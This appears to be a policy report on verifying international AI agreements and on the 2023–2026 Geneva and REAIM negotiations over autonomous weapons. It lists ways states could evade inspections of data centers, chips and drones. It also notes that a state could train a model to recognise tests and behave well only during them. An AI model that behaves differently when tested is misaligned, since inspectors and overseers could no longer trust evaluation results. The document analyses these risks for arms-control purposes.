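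*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for finding secret data centers and training runs, along with ways to evade them.

| Access needed | Methods | Ways to evade them |
|---|---|---|
| None | Satellites, energy monitoring, customs records, financial records, whistleblowers | Build underground, hide inside a power plant, buy through shell companies, keep the staff small |
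| Permission from the inspected state | Visits to data centers, chip factories and AI developers | Hide hardware, doctor the logs, use an unregistered developer |
| Agreement on chip design | Chips that report their location or forbidden uses | Alter the chip's built-in software, fake its location |

The study cites precedents for these methods but no tests of them on AI. Its closest precedent for a chip that reports forbidden uses is a line of Nvidia graphics cards designed to detect and slow cryptocurrency mining. Miners soon found ways around the restriction.

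Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine which detection methods still work as the forbidden project gets smaller. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, but missed four smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, but has located the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fuller search would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips if its owner tries to conceal it.

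A hidden cluster's capability depends on its size and on the treaty's cap. The times below assume that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training runs at 40 percent of that speed.

| Hidden cluster (H100 chips) | What an outsider might notice | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nothing unusual; it fits in a 12-meter container | 8 years | 790 years |
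| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers that look too large for the building | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A large industrial site | 3 days | 10 months |

Proposals for a ban set the cap anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A state that hid 10,000 chips would need about eight years to break the highest of these caps and three days to break the lowest. A high cap is much easier to verify, but it permits more capable models, and better algorithms let developers do more under the same cap. If the parties lowered the cap to keep up, they would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

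Inspectors can also check that registered chips are where their owners say they are. In the scheme that Baker describes, which builds on work by Yonadav Shavit, inspectors pick serial numbers at random and the operator has to produce those chips. If a violation takes M chips out of a stock of N, the number of checks needed to catch it with probability p is

ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − M/N).

If there are 20.2 million chips and a violation uses 10,000 of them, inspectors need about 4,650 checks for a 90 percent chance of detecting it. To have the same chance every month, they would need twelve times as many checks a year. Gan's AI pause would need at least a 32 percent chance of detection within a year to hold, which would take fewer than 800 checks. Baker allowed for growth to 2.5 billion chips and estimated 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year, depending on the size of the violation. By Baker's rough estimate,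 IAEA inspectors already examine about 140,000 items a year. But this method can't find unregistered chips.

A registry would show a rival where the data centers are, which could help it choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

### Checking what a data center computes

After inspectors find a data center, they still have to learn what it does. They can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that computations leave no physical trace. Inspectors therefore need records. Good records could support a cap on the size of a training run, a ban on certain training data, or one of Baker's example rules, which requires large models for autonomous weapons to go through training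 that reduces unintended behavior.

The operator makes training checkable by saving copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and code. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, rerun them and see whether they get the same result. If 5 percent of the intervals are false, 59 checks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. An operator could also leave a whole run out of the records, so inspectors compare the recorded amount of computing with the amount implied by the data center's power use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a small project could go undetected within the margin of error of the power readings, and that researchers still need ways to detect data and code designed to pass a rerun.

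Rerunning part of the training requires the model itself, which is what the operator most wants to protect. One solution is to let a computer do the inspection and release only a verdict. Some AI chips, including the H100, contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area where the chip's owner can't see or change the code and data. The chip signs a record of which software ran there, so, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains, the evidence comes from the chip and not from its operator.

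Chip-based verification works only if both sides trust the company that designed the chip, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the AI safety organization FAR.AI. A Chinese inspector would have to trust Nvidia, an American company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that attackers can extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use and timing, and that owners may have to replace their chips if someone breaks the encryption built into them.

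Two proposals from June 2026 do not need a chip that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that sits on the cables carrying a cluster's traffic. Optical splitters copy the light signal without any electronics that could tamper with it. Each side can then compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors can later use the hash to check that the operator has handed over the real records. The device is still a design, and its inventors expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

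*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working paper, proposes equipment that operators could add to existing data centers, in principle using off-the-shelf parts. Confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. Guards and inspectors would have to check that the equipment was installed and wired correctly.

The nearest thing to a working example is a demonstration that OpenMined, a nonprofit, ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. According to an April 2026 article in Lawfare, it showed how two parties can inspect the code for a test while protecting each other's secrets. But the partners were cooperating, and none had a government's reasons or resources to attack the system. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that researchers have recently measured and reduced leaks in six narrow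 verification tasks, which is far from protecting a whole monitoring system against a hostile state.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would install special-purpose hardware in the data centers and build another data center, checked by both sides, to run confidential tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also concludes that states could become confident in such checks, but predicts that cheaters could evade the technical ones until engineers solve a long list of problems.

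Whistleblower programs, interviews and spying need no new technology. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which three insiders exposed misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch and received $83 million in awards. A defense ministry can make such exposure much less likely by staffing a secret project with a few loyal people.

### Testing how a model behaves

An agreement could, for example, require that military models never recommend a nuclear launch, or that they always stop when a commander withdraws an order. Inspectors would run each model through simulated situations and count the failures. Unlike a cap on computing power, such a rule could in principle apply to small models as well as large ones.

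Tests are poor at ruling out rare failures. If a model breaks the rule once in 10,000 situations, inspectors need about 23,000 independent tests for a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one violation. The tests must also resemble the situations the model will face in war, and in the experiments with simulated crises, small changes in wording could change a model's behavior a lot. Methods for interpreting neural networks are still too immature to make up for these limits of testing.

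A state could cheat by submitting one model and fielding another. A hash can prove that two copies are identical, but inspectors would have to read the copy in the weapon. A state could also train its model to recognize a test and behave well during it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a dilemma for inspectors. If they reveal their questions in advance, the state can prepare its model to pass, but if they keep the questions secret, the state can't be sure that they aren't extracting more information than they need. The two sides can limit what inspectors learn by letting only a pass or fail result leave the test computer, since more detailed results might show a rival which situations confuse the model, and so how to defeat it.

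### Inspecting the weapon

Inspectors have much less to count when weapons are small and autonomous. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their control software, so inspectors would have to read that software to tell them apart. According to an article in Lawfare, armed forces would probably consider this much too intrusive.

Matthew Mittelsteadt's 2021 report for CSET proposes narrower inspections to determine whether a machine contains AI and, if so, which functions the AI could command. Inspectors would examine only "verification zones," the subsystems that AI must not control, such as the one that releases a weapon. The rest of the software would stay secret. Inspectors could also look for AI chips and trace their connections. Mittelsteadt assumes this would reveal few design secrets because most of a chip's details are invisible to the naked eye.

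These inspections could support a rule that no AI may control the release of a weapon. However, a state could get around the rule by running the AI at a control station and sending its commands to the drone by radio. Inspectors who found a radio link and no AI chip in the drone might wrongly conclude that a person controls the weapon. An ordinary processor can also run a small model, so the absence of an AI chip proves little. Inspectors would have to examine the control stations too, where they would learn more about how an army fights than they would from the drones.

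Once a drone has passed inspection, both sides need to know that nobody has changed it. CSET suggests recording a hash of the approved code for later comparison. This detects any change if inspectors can read the code directly, but a drone under its owner's control could report the old hash. CSET also suggests a sensor that picks up the faint radiation electronics give off when they run code and flags unusual patterns. The sensor is theoretical, and the owner would have to agree to its installation. CSET calls for more research on whether the methods in its report would work and whether armies could use them in practice.

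Random sampling of drones helps only against a lasting violation. If a state has secretly converted 10 percent of its fleet, inspectors who examine 22 drones chosen at random have a 90 percent chance of finding a converted one, however large the fleet. But if the state plans to convert the whole fleet on the eve of a war, every drone will pass inspection until then. The models of transparency imply that a cap on the size of the fleet would work better than inspections against this kind of breakout.

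Wartime use produces evidence that inspections can't. According to another Lawfare article, Ukraine and Russia lose drones in huge numbers, and investigators can recover flight logs, images and video from the wrecks and trace their components. Even if only one wreck in a hundred contained readable evidence of autonomy, investigators would almost certainly catch an army that lost 500 autonomous drones. With ten losses, the chance of detection would be about 10 percent. A state could reduce these chances by encrypting or erasing the drones' memory. The evidence arrives only after the weapons have been in use, so it can support retaliation but can't prevent a surprise.

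### Showing that a person approved an attack

Examining a downed drone may reveal that it could choose its own target, but not whether it did. To show that it followed the rule "no strike without a person's approval," a state would need a record of each decision. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed such a system in 2013. The control station could save the images the operator saw, the order and the time, and send a hash of the record to a neutral body. If a rival later challenged a strike, the state would have to produce the record that matched the hash. A false record written after the accusation would not match.

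The hash shows that nobody has changed the record since the state made it, but it can't show that the record was true to begin with. A program could press the button, and a state could create a false record for every strike in advance. A state could also keep some strikes out of the system and deny carrying them out. Cameras or fingerprint readers at the control station would make faking harder, but they would require the kind of access that armies resist giving.

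Logs would work better for systems whose owners want to keep control of them, because those owners have little reason to fake approvals. Logs could also reveal careless approval. If a log showed that one officer had approved 100 strikes in an hour, or one every 36 seconds, a rival could reasonably doubt that the officer had examined each target. An agreement could therefore set a minimum time for each decision.

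The records would reveal what the operator's sensors could see and how the army chose its targets. Sharing only hashes of the records would still reveal how many strikes a state carried out and when, unless it sent the hashes in batches of a fixed size at regular times. Rival armies do not appear to have tested such a system with each other.

### Numbers for the models

The models of restraint need estimates of the chance and delay of detection, the cost of monitoring and the value of what inspectors learn, but the evidence provides only some of these.

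| Input | Large-scale training | Small autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a breach | Calculable for registered chips; no reliable estimate for hidden clusters | No estimate before use; possibly high after heavy losses |
| Delay | No estimate; a forbidden run may take only weeks | No estimate; an update could convert a fleet overnight |
| Cost | Rough estimates, similar to nuclear inspections | No estimate |
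| Military value of exposed secrets | No estimate | No estimate |

Detecting and calling out a nuclear arms control violation can take years even when verification works. The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty about five years after Russia began developing the prohibited missile. Baker still considers American monitoring plausibly adequate, because Russia probably hadn't finished testing the missile when it was accused and had deployed fewer than 100 five years later. A five-year delay would be much worse for a limit on AI training, because a state can copy a model as soon as the training run ends. Daley therefore argues that monitors have to detect a prohibited run while it is under way. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nobody can predict AI progress well enough to set detection deadlines like the IAEA's.

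Cost looks like a smaller obstacle for data centers. Baker found estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide, while the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. Even if AI chips produced all world output, Baker estimates that interruptions for inspections would cost about 0.006 percent of it, compared with 0.002 percent for nuclear plants. Baker calls these figures extremely rough, and they leave out the cost of designing secure hardware. Skilled staff may be harder to afford. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

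Combining methods raises the chance of detection but also produces more false alarms, for which no estimate exists either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies six largely independent layers of checks, from features inside the chips to national intelligence. If each layer caught 10 percent of breaches in a year and raised a false alarm in 2 percent of years without a breach, a single layer could never deter cheating, given the drone payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9. Six independent layers would catch 47 percent of breaches and raise a false alarm in 11 percent of years without a breach, which is enough to deter cheating if each alarm leads to six years of renewed racing. The benefit would shrink if one trick defeated several layers at once.

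Exposure, or how much an enemy could gain in a war from what its inspectors learned, is the hardest input to estimate. The cap on openness in Coe and Vaynman's model depends on it, and nobody has measured it for a data center or a drone. Daley warns that even a series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computing supply is. A rival could also store the reports and analyze them later with better AI.

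Better measurements would not settle how much detection is enough. In early 1963, Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from their calculations. Daley describes both as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required inspectors to verify.

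## Negotiations on military AI from 2023 to 2026

The texts on military AI that states agreed to between 2023 and 2026 are declarations of principle, a few statements by American and Chinese leaders, and a mandate for two more years of talks on autonomous weapons. None of them provides for inspections, so no government has yet had to decide how many would be enough.

### Declarations and summits

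In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. The United States presented its Political Declaration there and published a revised version that November. In the first version, Washington asked states to keep human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, but it dropped that line from the revised version.

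| Date | Text | Support | Some states that did not join |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Israel; Russia had no invitation |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration | Nearly 60 states by late 2024 | China, Russia, India |
| September 2024 | REAIM blueprint, Seoul | About 60 states, including the United States | China |
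| February 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States, China |

None of these texts is legally binding. Reuters reported from A Coruña that the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, saw governments in a prisoner's dilemma, wanting responsible limits but unwilling to restrain themselves against their adversaries. That description fits a weapons limit better than the proposed text, which asked for thorough testing, clear chains of command and human responsibility. A careful army wants most of those things whatever its rivals do. Signing would have required little sacrifice, so a refusal is weak evidence of how much a state would gain by breaking out. Delegates attributed some of the reluctance to strained relations between the United States and its European allies. The United States had also changed presidents since it endorsed the Seoul text.

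### Washington and Beijing

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. Two months earlier China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which contained much the same principle, so it must have objected to something else, perhaps another clause or the other countries endorsing it. The Lima statement includes no way to verify compliance, but little verification is probably needed, because neither leader has much reason to let a machine start a nuclear war.

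The United States and China added a confidence-building measure in September 2026. Axios reported, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the US government had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The channel will help only if both sides use it in a crisis.

Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen that November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" and gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

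An unwritten understanding can hold, as the American and Soviet pause in nuclear testing did for a time, but each side could usually detect the other's large tests. Nobody outside an army can see whether a person took part in a decision, and "involved" is vague, because an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour is involved in all of them. If the leaders did reach the agreement Bessent described, it lacks both the sharp line that Schelling thought unwritten limits need and any way to detect a breach.

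The Shenzhen meeting took place in the same week as the largest negotiation on autonomous weapons so far, in Geneva. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing *The Guardian*, reported that the United States described the leaders' discussion of human control but did not commit to a binding treaty.

### How the Geneva talks got to a decision

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its separate protocols each cover one kind of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument," without deciding what kind of instrument it would be (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs [UNODA], 2025).

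By December 2025 the experts had a provisional draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which characterized a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. They adopted a final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report calls for human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, according to the chair's account in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

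In the last week, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, in *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Austria's delegate complained in the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported for Reuters that the United States had formally approached at least six governments to win support for its position.

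A month later, 163 states voted in the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and that China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained. The fourteen states that opposed or abstained include several of those furthest along in building the weapons.

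### The November 2026 review conference

The parties met from 16 November to decide what should follow the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to begin negotiating a treaty. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a group led by Ireland, whose statement 50 states supported, had proposed three sessions totalling 25 days in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. The United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines.

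Russia first held up the conference over who could speak. The European Union attends as an observer and has used its time to condemn the war in Ukraine. In the days before the conference, Russia refused to approve the agendas of two smaller CCW meetings unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner," and both meetings ended without an agenda. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU*, reports that Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and that the United States also objected. The same dispute stopped the main conference on its first day and pushed most of the week's talks behind closed doors.

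The table relies on *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold followed the changes to the mandate closely, and he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

| Time | What the proposed mandate told states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments," with each choice still open |
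| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly restates existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations, and it also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". Diplomats told *The Guardian* that the Russians stalled on purpose while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. "Nobody's innocent," he said, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*.

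The experts now have two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a legally binding text was "still open," Anews reported. The parties have moved from working on the elements of an instrument, under the 2023 mandate, to developing the instrument itself. This is a real but small step after twelve years, and any party can still block the next one.

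In the following days there were reactions but, it seems, no new diplomatic move. The Greek site InfoCom reported on 24 November, in *ΟΗΕ* (2026), that some observers and former military officials wanted states to prepare for talks outside the convention.

### The reasons for refusing

Russia's delegate argued at the preparatory meeting in September that international humanitarian law, the body of rules that protects civilians and limits how armies fight, already covers weapons that use AI. Russia saw no convincing argument for additional preventive bans, and the delegate said autonomous weapons could even reduce the harm that the law exists to limit. The delegate agreed that human control matters but said each state should choose its own form of it. The delegate also said that taking the subject to any other forum would be counterproductive.

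The United States has changed its votes on autonomous weapons more than its arguments. In 2021 a US official rejected a binding text and proposed a code of conduct, according to SpaceWar's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). Two years later a State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that negotiating a treaty amid such basic disagreements was "likely to fail." The spokesperson said states should clarify how existing law restricts autonomous weapons before they could responsibly develop a treaty. In 2026 the United States still preferred guidelines, arguing that the law of war already provides a framework, and Russia, India and Turkey agreed. However, the United States voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 but against the 2026 resolution, which asked for more.

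Both governments are right that the law of war already applies. Supporters of a treaty agree with them on this, but not on whether the general rules are enough. An army must distinguish civilians from combatants, but no rule specifies how long or over how large an area a drone may search for targets on its own before its commander can no longer judge whom it will hit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

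The State Department's 2023 argument has held up poorly. The experts reached a common text in September 2026, roughly the groundwork the department had asked for, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. This suggests that lack of common ground was never the only obstacle, though it doesn't show that the earlier argument was insincere, because different people now run American policy.

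### What a veto does to a text

The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. A clear merit of this mechanism is that every agreement satisfies the participation condition, meaning that every party finds it at least as good as the existing situation.

A proposal is more likely to be blocked when more parties can object. If each of 128 states independently had a 1 percent chance of objecting strongly enough to block a proposal, it would have a 28 percent chance of passing. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite studied a more general version of this problem in 1990. They showed that when every member of a group has a veto and privately knows what a shared project is worth to it, the chance of carrying out a worthwhile project can shrink toward zero as the group grows.

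A veto also shapes what the others propose. Suppose rules range in strictness from 0 (no rule) to 10 (a complete ban), and each state prefers rules closer to its favorite level. A state whose favorite level is 1 will accept anything up to 2, because 2 is no further from 1 than 0 is. If 125 states want 8 and three want 1, the strictest rule that can pass is 2. If even one state wants 0, no rule can pass. The majority in Geneva kept weakening its text to find out what the most reluctant state would accept.

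Russia used its veto to bargain over the European Union's speeches about Ukraine, which were unrelated to the weapons rules. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that a state's power to withhold agreement "can generate disproportionate leverage."

A CCW protocol binds only the states that separately consent to it, so no state needs the veto to avoid being bound. Russia could have let the others negotiate and then declined to join. Its resistance to the negotiation itself suggests that it expected a treaty to harm it even if it stayed out, perhaps through public pressure or by making suppliers nervous. It may also have wanted to deny the EU and its members a diplomatic success.

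The same loss explains why a blocking state might concede anything. Suppose a treaty written elsewhere would mean a loss of 2 for the state, and it sees a 30 percent chance that the majority will leave if it blocks everything. Its expected loss from blocking everything is then 0.6, so it will accept a mandate that keeps the majority in the negotiations and involves a smaller loss. A two-year process in which the state keeps its veto fits that description well. If the chance of a walkout were 80 percent, the state would accept a loss of up to 1.6. Even governments that would rather stay in the CCW therefore have a reason to prepare an alternative.

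Alternatively, under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can require a conference on a new protocol. A majority is 65 parties, and by August 2026, 66 had said they were ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign. Some of them might not sign a formal demand that the United States and Russia oppose. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. The majority could therefore probably start negotiations but would have trouble getting a protocol adopted.

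### Leaving the forum

Governments have negotiated outside the CCW for this reason before. Its 1996 review conference restricted landmines without banning them, and that October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, started what became the Ottawa Process by inviting other countries to return in 14 months and sign a ban. In 2007 Norway started the similar Oslo Process on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Both processes produced a treaty at a conference whose rules allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote. Neither conference needed a vote, since no state could expect to win concessions by holding out alone. The United States refused to sign the landmine ban after it failed to get the exceptions it wanted, including one for the Korean peninsula.

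| Agreement | Could one state block it? | Great powers inside | Great powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding laser protocol (1995) | Yes | United States, Russia, China | None |
| Landmine ban (1997) | No | Britain, France | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | No, after the General Assembly voted | Britain, France, China (from 2020) | United States, Russia, India |
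| Cluster munitions ban (2008) | No | Britain, France | United States, Russia, China, India |

The ban on blinding lasers is the ICRC's favorite precedent. ICRC (2026) argues that states stopped these lasers before their use became widespread and can do the same with autonomous weapons. But armies gave up little under that ban, so even the most reluctant state was near 10 on the scale above. Autonomous drones are closer to landmines, which armies had used for decades and thought they needed.

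Treaties made without the largest powers have had some influence on those powers. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* notes that the United States never joined the landmine ban but over time stopped laying mines and reduced its stockpile. This influence did not stop Washington from sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and landmines in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine ban. Each had been restraining itself beside a neighbor that never joined, which gave it the payoff S, and the invasion of Ukraine made S look much worse.

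Whether it is worth leaving a consensus forum depends on who owns the weapons. In the earlier example, consensus allows a rule of strictness 2. If the three reluctant states hold 80 percent of the weapons, an outside treaty of strictness 8 would cover the other 20 percent, for an average of 1.6, slightly worse than consensus. If they hold only 60 percent, the outside treaty averages 3.2 and is better. If one state will accept no rule at all, consensus yields 0 and any outside treaty is an improvement. The calculation assumes that members comply and outsiders ignore the treaty completely. The American record on landmines suggests that the second assumption is a little pessimistic.

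The last case may be the relevant one for autonomous weapons. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, says that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. Such a treaty would do little about a war between great powers, but it could do more to limit the spread of these weapons if members agreed to control sales. APR's *Killer robots* reports that Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some autonomous weapons are already easy to buy or build, even for criminal groups. If the treaty could take effect only after the main military powers ratified it, they would regain their veto.

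The Arms Trade Treaty is a precedent for a middle course between adopting a treaty by consensus and negotiating one outside the consensus forum. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a consensus conference in March 2013, and a week later its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Negotiators had written the text to win everyone's agreement, so it suited more of the large powers than a treaty negotiated outside the forum would have. China joined in 2020. The United States signed but later announced that it would not ratify. If the Geneva experts produce a reasonable draft by 2028 and one or two states block it, its supporters could also take it to the General Assembly.

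### Which game the states are playing

A state that refuses limits today may be in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and an agreement is possible in both. It may instead prefer that both sides field the weapon rather than neither (R > C), which game theorists call deadlock. Inspections and reassurance do not help in a deadlock, and only a payment, a threat or a change of mind will.

Russia's conduct looks most like deadlock. It is fighting a war in which drones do much of the killing, it argued that autonomous weapons have advantages, and it resisted even the word "negotiate." Its delegate's September statement did not mention a fear that others would cheat, the natural complaint in a prisoner's dilemma. However, a state in a prisoner's dilemma would also see no point in negotiating if it thought verification was hopeless, and it might prefer to talk about legal principles instead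 of its fears.

| State | Public conduct | Reading it seems to fit | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Blocks negotiation, praises the weapons' advantages | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma with no hope of enforcement |
| United States | Accepts guidelines, rejects binding rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock, if it expects to stay ahead |
| China | Abstains in New York, open to a protocol in Geneva | Assurance game | Any of the three, sheltered by other states' vetoes |
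| Austria and other sponsors | Want binding rules quickly | Restraint as first choice | Little to give up |

The readings in the last column are hard to rule out because a state loses little by supporting a treaty that another state is almost certain to block. Suppose a treaty would reduce a state's payoff by 4, and backing it earns the state 0.5 in goodwill. If the treaty has a 5 percent chance of passing, the expected loss from supporting it is 0.2, so the state backs a treaty it does not want adopted. If the chance were 50 percent, the expected loss would be 2 and the state would oppose the treaty. Consensus therefore hides preferences as well as blocking agreements, because states that share Russia's view can let Russia take the blame, which may be what Meyer meant.

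China's position is the hardest to interpret. It abstained in October, and a month later *The Guardian* counted it among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls its position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity." A government that really wanted joint restraint might behave this way while it waited to see what Washington would do, but so might one that expected Washington and Moscow to spare it from ever having to choose.

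Opposition is hard to read too. A state that would accept limits on the right terms has reason to look unwilling, like the leader in the bargaining models that exaggerates its loss to get a larger payment. A delegation that says it has no instructions may be truthfully reporting that its government has not decided. Reports also disagree about which states wanted what. NPR listed France and Germany among the states calling for a timetable toward binding rules, while the account that Antena 3 relayed from *The Guardian* put both among the opponents of a binding law. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reported that France was promoting a mixture of binding and non-binding measures, a position that a reporter could describe as either support or opposition.

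A government's answer would mean more if the government had to give something up. The United States could offer to accept a binding limit on one kind of autonomous weapon if Russia and China accepted inspections. A refusal from either would then be informative. China could sign the demand for an Article 8 conference, which might lead to one. None of the three has publicly made such an offer.
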